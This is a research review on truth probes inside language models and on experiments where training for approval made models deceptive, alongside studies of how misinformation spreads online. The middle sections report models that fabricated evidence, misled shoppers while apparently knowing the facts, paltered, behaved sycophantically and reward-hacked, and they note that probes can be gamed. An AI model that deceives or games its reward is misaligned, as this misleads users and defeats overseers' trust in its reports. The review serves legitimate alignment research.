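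A successful probe shows that a weighted sum of the model's activations can separate true test statements from false ones. It doesn't show that the model uses the information this sum extracts. Levinstein and Herrmann (2023), in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, compare a probe to someone who forecasts share prices by reversing the advice of an uncle who is always wrong. The forecasts are accurate and depend entirely on the uncle, but he doesn't believe them. The probe may also have learned a shortcut, as many misinformation classifiers did.

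### One direction for many topics

*The Geometry of Truth* (Marks and Tegmark, 2023) tested for both problems in Meta's LLaMA-2 models. In the two larger models, probes trained on number comparisons, such as "Sixty-one is larger than seventy-four", were over 95% accurate on statements about the meanings of Spanish words. The probes also measured more than how likely the text was. In the largest model, "France" is the most probable country after "The city of Paris is not in", so the more probable sentences of this kind tend to be false. Probes trained to separate likely from unlikely text did worse than chance on such sentences.

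To test whether the model uses the direction, Marks and Tegmark added it to the activations of false statements while the model was labeling them "true" or "false". They scored the effect from 0, meaning no change, to 1, meaning the model labeled false statements "true" as confidently as it did true ones. In the largest model, a direction computed from statements about cities and their negations scored 0.81. But a direction computed from likely and unlikely text still scored 0.68, even though it was a poor classifier, and they could not explain why. A successful intervention is therefore weaker evidence of a truth representation than it seems. They also acknowledge that they cannot distinguish "true" from "commonly believed" using simple, uncontroversial statements.

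Early truth probes handled negated statements poorly. Levinstein and Herrmann rebuilt an earlier probe design on a LLaMA model with about 30 billion parameters. It classified 81–83% of scientific statements correctly but only 37–41% of their negated versions, which is worse than guessing. Adding the original statements and a different set of negated ones to the training data raised accuracy on the negated versions to only 53–60%. In *Truth is Universal* (2024), Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler found two relevant directions. One separates true from false statements whether or not they are negated, while the other separates them in opposite ways for affirmative and negated statements. According to *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026), a classifier built on this finding reached 94% accuracy on a test set of unambiguous lies and truths.

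Poulis and colleagues later traced the two directions through the layers of Llama 3.1 8B. In layers 4 to 10, a probe trained on statements without "not" almost always ranked false negated statements above true ones. In the middle layers, the general truth direction dominated and this reversal disappeared. They conclude that the pair of directions is a stage in the model's processing. Directions for arithmetic and for counting items in a list emerged in later layers and were less stable.

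Other recent findings differ on how well probes generalize. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) reports that probes trained on simple statements carry over well to question answering. *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* (2025) finds that common linear classifiers do not capture reliable directions, and adds a third category for statements the model has too little information to judge.

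### Finding truth without labels

Researchers can label only statements whose truth they know, which excludes the cases where a probe would be most useful. Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, proposed a method that needs no labels, called contrast-consistent search. It starts from yes-or-no questions and answers each one both ways, for example "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No". One of the two must be true and the other false. The method subtracts the average activations of all the "Yes" texts from each "Yes" text, and does the same for "No", so that the probe cannot simply detect the last word. The probe then gives the two texts probabilities p⁺ and p⁻ of being true, and training minimizes

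loss = [p⁺ − (1 − p⁻)]² + [min(p⁺, p⁻)]²

The first term rewards consistency, since the probabilities of a statement and its negation should add up to 1. The second rewards confidence, because otherwise the probe could satisfy the first by assigning every statement a probability of 0.5.

| p⁺ | p⁻ | Consistency term | Confidence term | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.05 |
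| 0.99 | 0.01 | 0 | 0.0001 | 0.0001 |
| 0.01 | 0.99 | 0 | 0.0001 | 0.0001 |

The last two rows have opposite answers but the same loss, so the formula finds two groups without identifying which is true. Dawid and Skene's method for estimating raters' accuracy has the same symmetry. Burns and colleagues used whichever assignment gave the higher accuracy, though they also describe a way to choose between the two without labels.

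Averaged over five models and ten datasets, the method answered 71.2% of questions correctly, compared with 67.2% for the models' own answers and 83.7% for a probe trained with labels. Another test put wrongly answered questions at the start of the prompt. This lowered the accuracy of one model, UnifiedQA, from 80.4% to 70.9%, but the probe still got 83.8% right. The false examples had changed the model's answers without removing the information the probe used.

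### What the method finds instead

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023) proved in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* that a probe can reach the lowest possible loss by tracking any yes-or-no property of the questions. For example, a probe could output p⁺ = 1 and p⁻ = 0 for questions with an odd number of words, and the reverse for questions with an even number. Its outputs would be perfectly consistent and confident, so both terms of the loss would be zero. The loss doesn't favor truth over word count, so the probe will tend to find whatever property is most prominent in the activations.

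Farquhar and colleagues added either "Banana" or "Shed" at random to prompts about film reviews. The probes' accuracy at judging whether a review was positive fell to 50%, while many probes separated the two added words perfectly. When the prompt instead included the opinion of a character called Alice, the probes predicted her opinion. In a subtler version, the examples included an explanation that Alice always misclassifies companies because she dislikes capitalism. Almost half of the probes then gave her answer for companies and the correct answer for everything else. Farquhar and colleagues caution that the probes may not represent Alice's beliefs as such. In the version that stated her opinion, for instance, the probes could have detected only whether the word she used matched the proposed answer.

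This is a serious problem for models trained on user-generated content. Farquhar and colleagues point out that representing superstitions and the beliefs of political groups and cultures would help a model predict internet text. Each set of beliefs can be as consistent under negation as the truth. Consistency alone therefore cannot separate a coherent falsehood from a fact, so the identification argument also applies inside the model.

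Levinstein and Herrmann found that the method fails even on plain statements and their negations. Its accuracy was 50–57%, where 50% is the lowest possible score, and most of the probes had learned to detect the word "not". They argue that labels would not fully solve the problem, because researchers can label only clear cases, where "true" and "true and commonly believed" apply to the same statements.

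### Why a truth direction might form

*Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, by Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues, suggests that pretraining produces a truth direction because false statements tend to appear alongside other false statements, so encoding whether a statement is false helps a model predict what follows. For example, a page that calls the moon landing a hoax is more likely than most to claim that the Earth is flat.

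They tested this on MAVEN-FACT, a collection of news articles in which annotators had marked the factual status of each event mentioned. Of the 71,274 mentions whose status was marked as certain, 2.09% were "certain-false". If these were independent, two mentions from the same article would both be certain-false about 0.044% of the time. The actual figure was 0.09%, about twice as high. So if one mention is certain-false, the chance that another mention in the same article is also certain-false rises from 2.1% to about 4.3%.

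This support is weaker than it appears because labels of this type record how a text presents an event. For example, "the minister did not resign" contains a mention of a resignation that is labeled certain-false, even if the sentence is true. The test therefore shows that denied events cluster in news articles. False claims on forums may cluster more strongly, but that would have to be measured separately.

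To find out whether clustering could produce a truth direction, Ravfogel and colleagues trained a tiny model on texts of four tokens: a subject, its attribute, a second subject and its attribute. An example is "France, Paris, Churchill, British". In a share ρ of the texts, both attributes are correct, and in the rest both are random. If there are many possible attributes, a model that works out from the first pair which kind of text it is reading can lower its average loss on the last token by

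−ρ ln ρ − (1 − ρ) ln(1 − ρ)

This is 0.69 when half the texts are true and 0.06 when 99% are, so the gain is smaller, but not zero, when false texts are rare.

The model first memorizes that France goes with Paris. When it reads an attribute, it adds contributions from the subject and the attribute, which have opposite signs and cancel if the pair matches what it memorized. In the simplest case, where every contribution has size one, the sum has length 0 for "France, Paris" and length 2 for "France, Rome". A linear probe cannot use this difference yet, because the sums for false pairs point in many directions. The network then rescales every list of activations to the same length, so a large sum shrinks the components that all texts share, and a linear probe can detect that. The rescaling also lowers the loss by making the model less confident about the second attribute after a false first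 pair.

When 99% of the texts were true and all the weights were trained, the model memorized the pairs within about 1,000 training batches. The truth direction appeared abruptly after about 7,500 batches. It formed later when 99.9% of the texts were true, and did not form when all of them were. Small transformers trained on English sentences, paired so that both were true or both were false, went through the same two phases.

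In Llama 3 8B, an ordinary pretrained model, the correct word was also less probable after false context, by a factor of about 4.5 when two false sentences came before it instead of two true ones. Moving the activations in one layer toward the average for true statements tended to make the correct word more probable again. These results fit the idea that a truth direction affects whether a model follows false statements with more errors, though Ravfogel and colleagues do not claim that large models use the toy model's mechanism.

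In the toy model, though, the "true" attribute is only the one that appears most often with a subject. If a misconception were more common than the correct claim in the training text, the same mechanism would represent the misconception as true and the correct claim as a sign of an unreliable document.

### Separating "true" from "believed" and "likely"

*Believe It or Not* (2025) comes closest to testing this in existing models. It trained models on invented documents that present a false fact as true. On multiple-choice questions, truth probes then tended to score the false fact as true. Stating the false fact in a prompt had a similar effect, but those scores fell more than the trained models' scores when another prompt encouraged the model to scrutinize its beliefs. The probes were less reliable on chat transcripts, where they gave the false facts high scores even in the original model.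 A truth probe's score can therefore merely reflect what a model has absorbed from text, even if that text was wrong.

Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026), in *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, tested whether probe scores shift toward the beliefs of the character a model is playing. They fine-tuned Llama 3.3 70B to answer as historical figures and probed it on falsehoods those people would have believed, such as the claim that a "luminiferous aether" carries light. On a scale where the average false statement scores 0 and the average true one scores 1, the training raised the scores of these claims by only 0.05, although the model played its characters convincingly. The claims ended up at 0.43, and most of that score was presumably there before the training. This suggests that a probe also responds to how plausible or familiar a falsehood is. Sturgeon and colleagues acknowledge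 that their probes may track coherence or likelihood.

The most direct tests come from von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*. They built three datasets in which truth conflicts with something that usually accompanies it:

| Property set against truth | How the test does it |
|---|---|
| Likelihood | The prompt shows wrong answers earning points, so another wrong answer becomes more likely than the right one |
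| A character's belief | The model plays Nora, who privately believes that 7 × 6 = 13 but may or may not say so |
| Following instructions | The prompt asks for square brackets, and only the wrong answer uses them |

Eight earlier probes each failed at least one of the three tests. A new probe passed all three after training on elementary facts, including answers that conflicted with the instructions. Better training data can therefore remove particular shortcuts. However, von Klinski and colleagues kept only questions that the model answered correctly in its ordinary role as an assistant, so their tests measure whether a probe can recover what the model normally says. They don't cover misconceptions that the model has absorbed as true.

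### When a model represents the truth but does not report it

If a probe is right where the model's answer is wrong, the model has the relevant information, and more accurate training text may not fix the error. Pretraining can cause this gap by rewarding the model for continuing a thread of false claims, and training on approval can cause it if the model learns to predict what raters will approve. Developers would then need to change which answers training rewards, or shift the activations while the model writes. If the model has learned a popular misconception as true, the probe and the answer will agree, and both will be wrong. Better data or outside evidence could help, but the probe would not reveal that either is needed.

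Probes are not yet reliable enough to show which case applies to a given answer. *Did you lie?* (Cooney, 2026) tested four lie detectors, including two activation probes, on 31 open models with 2 billion to 1 trillion parameters. When prompts induced the models to lie, detection was better on more capable models. Both probes did much worse on 13 models that had learned to lie in training and whose written reasoning revealed their hidden beliefs. A detector that read this reasoning did much better, with a balanced accuracy of 82%, though partly because the selection favored such models.

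Training a model to satisfy a probe would also make the probe's score a proxy for honesty, and the model's activations could change in ways that raise the score without making the model more honest. A probe that looks for falsehoods also has none to detect when a model misleads people without stating any. *Probing the Limits of the Lie Detector Approach to LLM Deception* (Berger, 2026) found that some open models reliably mislead in this way.

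## Training experiments that reward audience or user approval

Researchers test whether training on approval teaches models to predict what their raters will like instead of reporting the truth. They train a finished model on the approval of real or simulated people and compare its claims before and after. A single training run can need more than 20,000 judgments, so most of these experiments use another language model to simulate the audience.

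### What raters' choices reward

The raters' choices show what such training will encourage. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023) examined 15,000 pairs of answers, from a collection Anthropic had used to train reward models, in which people had chosen the better answer. GPT-4 compared the answers in each pair on 23 features, such as which was more truthful or better fitted the user's beliefs. A statistical model then estimated how much each feature influenced the choice with the others held constant.

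Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the features that best predicted which answer raters chose. Raters also favored truthful answers, and no single feature changed an answer's chance of being chosen by more than about 6 percentage points. Strong selection for the answers raters prefer could magnify either of these small effects.

Sharma and colleagues also tested crowd-workers, using 266 misconceptions. The workers chose between an answer that agreed with a misconception and one that corrected it and explained why. The agreeable answers were unusually persuasive, since each was the best of 4,096 attempts. The workers could not look anything up. They usually preferred the correction, but less reliably when the misconception was harder to recognize. The reward model for Claude 2, an Anthropic assistant from 2023, scored the agreeable answer higher for 45% of the hardest misconceptions.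 When the correction had no explanation, the reward model scored the agreeable answer higher for 95% of all the misconceptions.

These crowd-workers did not hold the misconceptions themselves. *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) reports ratings from people with a more personal stake. Each participant named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and discussed it with GPT-4o, which argued either for or against it. In the first study, which used a version without safeguards, participants rated the arguments for the conspiracy at 4.11 out of 5 and the arguments against it at 3.84. They also found the model more collaborative when it argued for the conspiracy, even though an automated fact-check rated 26.5% of its claims false in that condition, compared with 11.8% when it argued against.

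Costello and colleagues did not train a model on these ratings, but doing so would slightly favor the misleading conversations. The researchers suggest that the tone differed because participants had picked theories they found partly credible, so a model arguing against those theories had to challenge their judgment.

However, training on approval does not increase every kind of sycophancy. When Sharma and colleagues generated up to 32 answers to each question and kept the one that Claude 2's reward model scored highest, the model became less likely to adopt a user's wrong answer or repeat a user's mistake. During Claude 2's actual reinforcement learning, the model more often repeated users' mistakes and gave kinder feedback on arguments they liked. Claude 2 already did both before this stage, so earlier training probably contributed.

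### Likes from a simulated audience

El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, trained models to win likes, sales or votes. They used two open 8-billion-parameter models, Qwen3 and Llama 3.1. In the social media task, a model read a news article and wrote two posts about it. GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, then played 20 audience members, each with a short biography, and chose the post each would "like". El and Zou fine-tuned the model on the post the majority preferred and discarded the other. In a second method, called text feedback, the model also learned to predict the audience members' comments on the posts.

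El and Zou trained on 1,024 articles and tested on another 1,024. GPT-4o judged whether each test post contained disinformation. They repeated the experiment with a second audience, whose members were described only by age, sex, education, income and whether they lived in a city.

| Model and audience | Disinformation before training | After training on the preferred posts | After text feedback |
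|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, biographies | 1.66% | 3.97% | 4.79% |
| Llama, biographies | 7.78% | 6.64% | 5.53% |
| Qwen, demographic profiles | 2.70% | 2.38% | 4.79% |
| Llama, demographic profiles | 5.86% | 4.39% | 5.66% |

After training on text feedback from the audience with biographies, Qwen's posts won 57.5% of contests against the untrained model's posts. The number of posts with disinformation rose from about 17 to 49 out of 1,024, which the paper's abstract reports as a 188.6% increase. Llama's posts also became more popular, winning 52.4% of contests, but the share with disinformation fell from 7.78% to 5.53%, a drop the abstract doesn't mention.

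All eight training runs in the table made the posts more popular, but disinformation increased in only three of them. Some of the differences are probably noise. The untrained Llama scored 7.78% in one version of the experiment and 5.86% in the other with the same instructions, so a gap of about two points can appear without any training. The increase for Qwen after text feedback is more convincing because it occurred with both audiences.

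The results for the other tasks are also mixed. In the election task, disinformation rose by 1.3 to 1.5 points in all four runs that used biographies, but did not change on average in the runs that used demographic profiles. In the sales task, Llama's misrepresentation of products rose from 2.28% to 2.60% after text feedback, a relative increase of 14.0%. The abstract pairs this increase with a 6.3% gain in sales that came from the other training method. For elections, it pairs Llama's gain in votes with Qwen's increase in disinformation.

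A post counted as disinformation only if the judge found that it introduced numbers or other quantitative claims that were not in the article. In one example, an article reported at least 78 deaths in a bombing, and the trained model wrote that 80 people had died. This test would miss an invented quotation, and it would also flag a correct figure that the model had learned elsewhere. A manual check agreed with the judge on 18 of 20 posts, but 20 posts are too few to show that the judge can reliably measure changes of two or three points.

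The simulated audience is a more serious limitation. Its members saw the two posts but not the article, so they could reward a striking number but couldn't check whether the model had invented it. Many real readers are in the same position, but some already know the story or read the comments. El and Zou acknowledge that real users might penalize fabrication. The personas were also unusual. The two sample biographies in the paper belong to Dorothy from *The Wizard of Oz* and a washed-up actor from the comedy *Galaxy Quest*.

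El and Zou tested only sales pitches on real people. Thirty-eight participants made 925 choices between pitches by the trained and untrained Llama, and chose the trained model's pitch 56.2% of the time, close to the 55.9% win rate in the simulation. The simulated shoppers were therefore a reasonable guide to which pitches people prefer, but El and Zou did not test whether people also prefer posts with invented numbers.

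### What a model says and what it answers when asked directly

False claims became much more common in an experiment with a shopping assistant. In *Machine Bullshit*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) studied two models trained in earlier work to satisfy users, Llama 2 7B and Llama 3 8B. In each scenario, a customer sees the prices of three products and asks whether any of them has a certain feature, such as an OLED screen. The assistant also sees a list of each product's features. The researchers varied whether this list showed the feature as present, absent or not mentioned for the cheapest product, then measured how often the assistant claimed that the product had it.

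| What the assistant's list showed | Llama 3, before → after | Llama 2, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Feature present | 87.5% → 97.8% | 76.5% → 94.5% |
| Feature not mentioned | 20.9% → 84.5% | 22.3% → 79.1% |
| Feature absent | 11.8% → 67.9% | 18.8% → 70.9% |

The three cases were equally common, so the table also shows how much a customer could rely on a "yes". The product list supported 73% of Llama 3's positive claims before training and 39% after.

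Liang and colleagues then asked whether the models had become confused about the products or had stopped reporting what they knew. They put the same facts to each model as a multiple-choice question and took the probability it gave to "true" as its belief. Their "Bullshit Index" compares these beliefs with what the assistant told customers:

index = 1 − |r|

Here r is the correlation between the model's belief in a statement and whether it claims the statement is true. The index is 0 if the claims follow the beliefs perfectly and 1 if they are unrelated. A model that consistently says the opposite of what it believes also scores 0, because its claims still depend on its beliefs.

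Training on approval raised the index by 0.285. The models made positive claims much more often, even when they gave those claims a low probability in the multiple-choice test. Liang and colleagues conclude that the models mostly still knew the facts but had become less committed to reporting them, so training had made them less honest as well as less truthful. This conclusion depends on treating a multiple-choice answer as a belief, but that answer is also an output of the trained model.

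The trained models also paltered more, meaning they used true statements to mislead. For example, an adviser palters by praising a fund's past returns without mentioning its high risk. Paltering also became more harmful. After training, it was associated with a drop of 0.89 in the measure of how well users' purchases served them, compared with 0.49 before. Misleading language increased much less outside the shop, by roughly 4% to 10% on two other sets of questions.

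The shop was virtual, and the ratings measured immediate satisfaction, so the reward did not reflect whether customers later discovered they had been misled.

Liang and colleagues call such behavior reward hacking, in which a model earns its reward in a way its developers did not intend. They cite two earlier demonstrations from 2024. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, by Williams, Carroll and colleagues, studied models trained on user feedback. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, by Wen, Zhong and colleagues, found that training on human approval can make models better at misleading the people who judge their answers. The second paper is especially relevant because it involves human raters, who might have been harder to fool than simulated ones.

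### A reward for changing a juror's mind

Approval can also mean being persuaded. Wei, Desai and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization*, trained models to argue for convictions in criminal cases from the Old Bailey, London's central criminal court, dating from 1674 to 1913. The model acts as prosecutor and receives a fixed list of evidence. It sends three messages to a juror, played by another language model, who cannot see the list and reports a probability of conviction after each message. The prosecutor's reward is essentially

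reward = juror's final probability − juror's starting probability

Because the evidence is fixed, a judge can look for claims that have no basis in it. This is much harder in open-ended debates, where a speaker may bring in facts from anywhere.

Wei and colleagues trained two Qwen3 models, with 4 billion and 8 billion parameters. Before training, the smaller model raised a stubborn juror's probability of conviction by an average of 0.49, starting from 0.10. After 100 training steps, the increase was 0.86. The number of invented claims rose from about one per case to more than six, and nearly every case contained at least one. With a neutral juror, who started at 0.50, 73% of cases contained an invented claim. Both models also fabricated more when they tried to persuade a home buyer or a patient seeking nutrition advice, although they had trained only on jury trials.

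Across 8,800 arguments, Wei and colleagues found that the tactics most strongly associated with a larger change in the juror's belief included misrepresenting evidence, inventing it and telling the juror what to believe, but also legitimate tactics such as logical argument. The reward did not depend on whether a tactic was legitimate, so training could favor whichever effective tactics the model found most easily.

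The trained prosecutors also became worse at recognizing fabrications. Wei and colleagues collected invented claims and asked versions of the model from different stages of training whether each claim was true. Later versions accepted more of them. All versions made more mistakes when asked in the middle of the trial than when asked separately. Some fabrications may therefore have been errors the model could not detect, whereas the shopping assistants mostly seemed to know the facts they misreported.

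The increases were much larger in these trials and in the shop than in El and Zou's social media posts. The strength of the training may partly explain this. El and Zou made a single pass through posts that had each beaten one alternative, while Wei and colleagues repeatedly generated new arguments and rewarded the most persuasive. Falsehoods also help more in some tasks than in others. An invented witness can greatly strengthen a weak prosecution, but an invented number may add little to a post.

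The trial results come entirely from simulation. The same language model played the juror and identified the improper tactics, so its blind spots could affect both the reward and the measurement. Wei and colleagues acknowledge that real people might respond differently and have not tested whether larger models change in the same way.

### Instructions, demonstrations and penalties

Telling a model to be truthful can help when nothing in training rewards untruthfulness. In Costello and colleagues' second study, the ordinary GPT-4o had permission to lie, and 22.8% of its claims in favor of conspiracies were false. In the third study, they told it to use only accurate arguments, and the share of false claims fell to 5.9%. The average increase in participants' belief in the conspiracies fell from 11.9 to 4.6 points on a 100-point scale, while arguments against conspiracies remained about as effective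 as before. The participants were real people, but the model was not learning from their reactions.

Telling models to be honest did not prevent the problem when training rewarded persuasion. El and Zou told their models to seek likes "while staying faithful to the facts", and Wei and colleagues told their prosecutors to be honest about what they presented. Neither experiment tested prompts without these instructions, so the instructions may still have reduced the problem.

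Wei and colleagues also tested more detailed guidance by giving the prosecutor a list of 31 permitted tactics and 11 forbidden ones. Before reinforcement learning, the list reduced the number of forbidden tactics per case by 6.2% for the smaller model and 13.8% for the larger one. Adding examples of clean arguments written by GPT-5.4-mini, a more capable model, increased the reductions to 45.1% and 16.4%, respectively. But training still rewarded only the juror's change of mind, and the models quickly returned to forbidden tactics. They sometimes used a tactic that their own written reasoning identified as forbidden.

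Extra training taught the models to identify invented claims almost perfectly, but they used about as many forbidden tactics as models without that training.

Changing the reward had a larger effect. Wei and colleagues subtracted 0.3 for each kind of forbidden tactic that the judge found in a case. After 200 steps, models that also had the list of tactics used 56.7% fewer forbidden tactics for the smaller model and 55.3% fewer for the larger one. When training started from GPT-5.4-mini's examples, the reductions were 72.1% and 60.5%. The models also gained less persuasiveness. With the list and the penalty, their effect on the juror grew by 27.3% for the smaller model and 26.0% for the larger one, compared with about 76% and 132% without a penalty.

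The penalty worked better against pressure on the juror than against distorted evidence. One reason may be that it counted each kind of tactic only once per case, so six invented claims received the same penalty as one. The same judge applied the penalty and measured the improvement, so a model could have appeared to improve by learning tactics that this judge tends to miss. A separate judge or human review would help rule this out.

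Sharma and colleagues found that a request for truthfulness can work better when it is given to the reward model. They began each conversation that the reward model scored with a short exchange in which the user asked for truthful answers and the assistant agreed. The reward model then selected consistently less sycophantic answers than it did without the exchange. The request changed which answers scored well, so selecting high-scoring answers undermined it less.

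However, this method is limited by what the reward model can recognize as true. In a further test, Sharma and colleagues told a model to agree with users' misconceptions, generated 4,096 answers to each and used a reward model to choose the best. For the hardest misconceptions, Claude 2's ordinary reward model chose a sycophantic answer about 75% of the time. About 25% of the time, none of the answers was truthful. In about half of all cases, therefore, the reward model chose a false answer over a truthful one.

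## Studies of users and platforms: what people share and what ranking adds

Most of the audiences in the approval experiments were language models, which may not react to falsehoods as people do. Studies of real users can show whether people engage more with false content than with accurate content, whether ranking algorithms increase the difference, and whether people come to believe what they see. The answers to these questions can differ, since people sometimes share stories they don't believe and rumors can spread without being promoted by an algorithm.

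### Judging a headline and sharing it

Pennycook, Epstein and colleagues (2021), in *Shifting attention to accuracy can reduce misinformation online*, showed about 1,000 Americans 36 news stories taken from social media. Half of the stories were entirely false. Half favored Democrats, and the other half favored Republicans. One randomly chosen group judged whether each headline was accurate, and the other group said whether they would consider sharing it.

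| Headlines compared | Difference in how often people judged them accurate | Difference in how often people would share them |
|---|---|---|
| True and false | 55.9 points | 5.9 points |
| Favoring the participant's party and favoring the other party | 10.1 points | 19.3 points |

Participants could usually tell true headlines from false ones, but this ability hardly affected what they were willing to share. One false headline claimed that police had arrested over 500 "migrant caravaners" with suicide vests. 15.7% of Republicans judged it accurate, but 51.1% would have considered sharing it.

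These numbers can be used to estimate how much information a platform loses by recording shares instead of judgments. When a false headline favored their own party, 18.2% of participants judged it accurate and 37.4% would share it. If the average gaps between true and false headlines in the table also hold here, 74.1% would judge a true headline favoring their party accurate and 43.3% would share it. If true and false headlines are also equally common, one person's judgment that a headline is accurate raises the probability that it is true from 50% to 80%, while one person's willingness to share it raises the probability only to 54%.

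Pennycook and colleagues consider three reasons why people share false headlines. They may think the headlines are true, they may care more about something else, such as party loyalty, or they may not be thinking about accuracy. To separate these reasons, the researchers asked some participants to judge each headline's accuracy just before deciding whether to share it. If people then stop sharing a false headline, inattention was probably the cause. If they still share it, their judgment shows whether they believed it. By this estimate, inattention explained 51% of the willingness to share false headlines, mistaken belief 33%, and a preference for something other than accuracy 16%.

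A lighter reminder also helped. When participants first rated the accuracy of a single nonpolitical headline, the gap between true and false headlines in their later sharing decisions roughly doubled. They became less willing to share false headlines and no less willing to share true ones. Pennycook and colleagues then sent a similar request to 5,379 Twitter users who had shared links to Breitbart or Infowars, two sites that fact-checkers rate as untrustworthy, and the quality of the news these users shared afterwards improved. The Twitter result makes it less likely that the earlier effect arose only because participants wanted to please the researchers. Together, the results support the assumption that people value accuracy more on reflection than on impulse. Kleinberg and colleagues' model can apply to false posts only if this assumption holds.

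The survey does not show how often people share false stories in practice, because half of the headlines were false by design. In *Misinformation interventions and online sharing behaviour*, a study of Twitter users in September 2021, the control group posted more than 8 million tweets with links, and about 0.47% of those tweets linked to unreliable sites.

Ceylan, Anderson and Wood (2023), in *Sharing of misinformation is habitual, not just lazy or biased*, place more of the responsibility on the platforms. Drawing on studies with 2,476 participants, they argue that users learn from likes and other attention to share whatever attracts a reaction. Sharing then becomes a habit that the platform's cues can trigger without the user considering the consequences. The 15% of participants with the strongest habits spread about 30% to 40% of the false news, according to the University of Southern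 California's account of the research (Madrid, 2023).

This concentration alone does not show that habitual sharers are less discerning, since people who share more of everything will also share more false stories. One of the studies also tested whether accuracy reminders work on habitual sharers. If they don't, that would be an important limit on Pennycook and colleagues' findings. Transparent Replications' *Report #12* found many issues when it tried to reproduce the study's results from the original data and code. The idea that habit weakens the link between sharing and accuracy remains plausible, but the estimates need independent confirmation.

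A newer survey suggests that some reactions are more sensitive to accuracy than others. In *The clickbait paradox*, Vijaykumar asked 203 adults how they would react to mock posts. They said they would engage less with false posts overall, but not that they would share them less. They also said they would engage less with clickbait-style posts, but people do not always know or admit what they click on, so researchers also need records of actual behavior.

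### Fact-checked stories on Twitter

*The spread of true and false news online* (Vosoughi, Roy and Aral, 2018) is the best-known study of such records. It covers about 126,000 Twitter cascades (chains of reposts that each start with one tweet) from 2006 to 2017, all carrying stories that fact-checkers had investigated. Users were 70% more likely to retweet a false story than a true one. The largest 1% of false cascades reached between 1,000 and 100,000 people, while true ones rarely reached more than 1,000.

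Mosleh, Allen and Rand (2025) point out in *Divergent patterns of engagement with partisan and low-quality news* that the true stories fact-checkers select are not typical of accurate news. It is hard to say which way this biases the comparison. True claims that need checking are probably more striking than ordinary news, which would narrow the gap. But fact-checkers are also more likely to notice false stories that have already spread widely, which would widen it.

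Vosoughi and colleagues also found that false cascades had a different shape, with longer chains and more branching. Juul and Ugander reanalyzed the same data in *Comparing information diffusion mechanisms by matching on cascade size* (2021), comparing true and false cascades of equal size because large cascades tend to have longer chains whatever they contain. Almost all of the differences in shape disappeared. This suggests that true and false stories spread in much the same way, except that people are somewhat more likely to pass on the false ones, which is consistent with the finding that false stories spread further.

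A slight difference in how readily people pass a story on can produce a large difference in reach. In a simple model, each share leads on average to R further shares. If R is below 1, the expected number of shares, including the original post, is

1 + R + R² + R³ + … = 1 / (1 − R)

This gives 10 shares when R is 0.90 and 20 when R is 0.95, so a story that people are only about 6% more likely to pass on would get twice as many shares. By the same reasoning, the shape of the sharing tree may reveal little about truth beyond what its size does, which is discouraging for misinformation classifiers that use the tree.

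The shapes of cascades are also uncertain. Twitter's data link each retweet to the original tweet, not to the retweet through which the user found it, so researchers have to infer the path. *How the cascade inference problem distorts information diffusion* (2024) compares different assumptions about who reshared from whom. One measure it examines is structural virality, the average number of steps between two people in a cascade. Switching from either of two alternatives to the usual method, which relies on timing, changed the share of cascades below some level of virality by 20 or 22 percentage points. The total number of shares does not depend on these assumptions, so the finding that false stories spread further is more secure than the finding about shape.

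Other studies of fact-checked posts report much larger gaps. Allen's *Misinformation Amplification Analysis and Tracking Dashboard* compared the engagement on each false post with the same creator's recent average. The typical ratio was 2.9 on Instagram, 4.2 on Facebook, 6.1 on YouTube, 29 on TikTok and 35 on Twitter (now X). Comparing each post with its creator's own average removes differences in audience size. But fact-checkers tend to hear about a post after it has become popular, which can produce a high ratio even if falsehood has no effect on engagement.

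Suppose an account's posts usually get 100 reactions, but one in 100 goes viral and gets 10,000, regardless of whether it is true. The average is about 199 reactions per post. If fact-checkers examine only viral posts, each false post they find will have about 50 times the account's average number of reactions. Allen acknowledges this bias and partly addresses it by looking separately at the results for less prominent copies of the same claims, which fact-checkers find by searching. He also warns that the ratio is not the boost every false post gets, and describes it as the extra reach one could expect from "a well crafted lie".

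### The same user's posts on seven platforms

Mosleh and colleagues avoided the selection problem by collecting news links without waiting for fact-checkers to pick them out. Their data contain nearly 11 million posts from X, Bluesky, Truth Social, Gab, GETTR, Mastodon and LinkedIn, mostly from January 2024. They rated each post by the quality of the site it linked to, using combined expert ratings of 11,520 sites. They then compared each user's posts with other posts by the same user. In outline, the model is

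log(1 + likes + reshares) = user's usual level + b × source quality + error

The term for the user's usual level of engagement matters because people who post unreliable links may have more followers or write better posts. With this term in the model, b was negative on all seven platforms, so lower quality was associated with more engagement. A user's posts linking to the lowest-quality sites got about 7% more likes and reshares than the same user's posts linking to the highest-quality sites.

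The effect is consistent but very small. When quality was one standard deviation lower, engagement was only 0.011 standard deviations higher on the logarithmic scale. Selection by engagement can magnify a difference, but there is little difference here to magnify.

High-quality news also gets far more engagement in total, because people post it much more often. For example, suppose people post 90 links to good sources that get 100 reactions each, and 10 links to poor sources that get 107 each. The poor sources get more reactions per post, but only 1,070 of the 10,070 total reactions, or 10.6%. A platform that looks only at totals would conclude that its users prefer good sources, while a ranking system that compares individual posts would measure a slight advantage for poor ones.

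The gap seems to come more from weak engagement with major newspapers and agencies, such as *The New York Times* and Reuters, than from strong engagement with unreliable sites. Paywalls do not explain the gap, since the relationship remained when Mosleh and colleagues controlled for them. Followers may have less reason to react to news they have already seen elsewhere. If so, the 7% would partly reflect familiarity, and an accurate story from an obscure outlet might get as much engagement as a false one.

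The effect of political leaning, however, depended on the platform. News got more engagement where most other news shared its leaning, whether conservative or liberal. This matches the survey finding that people consider sharing stories that suit their side. A system trained on reactions from one platform could therefore learn a political preference opposite to the one it would learn from another.

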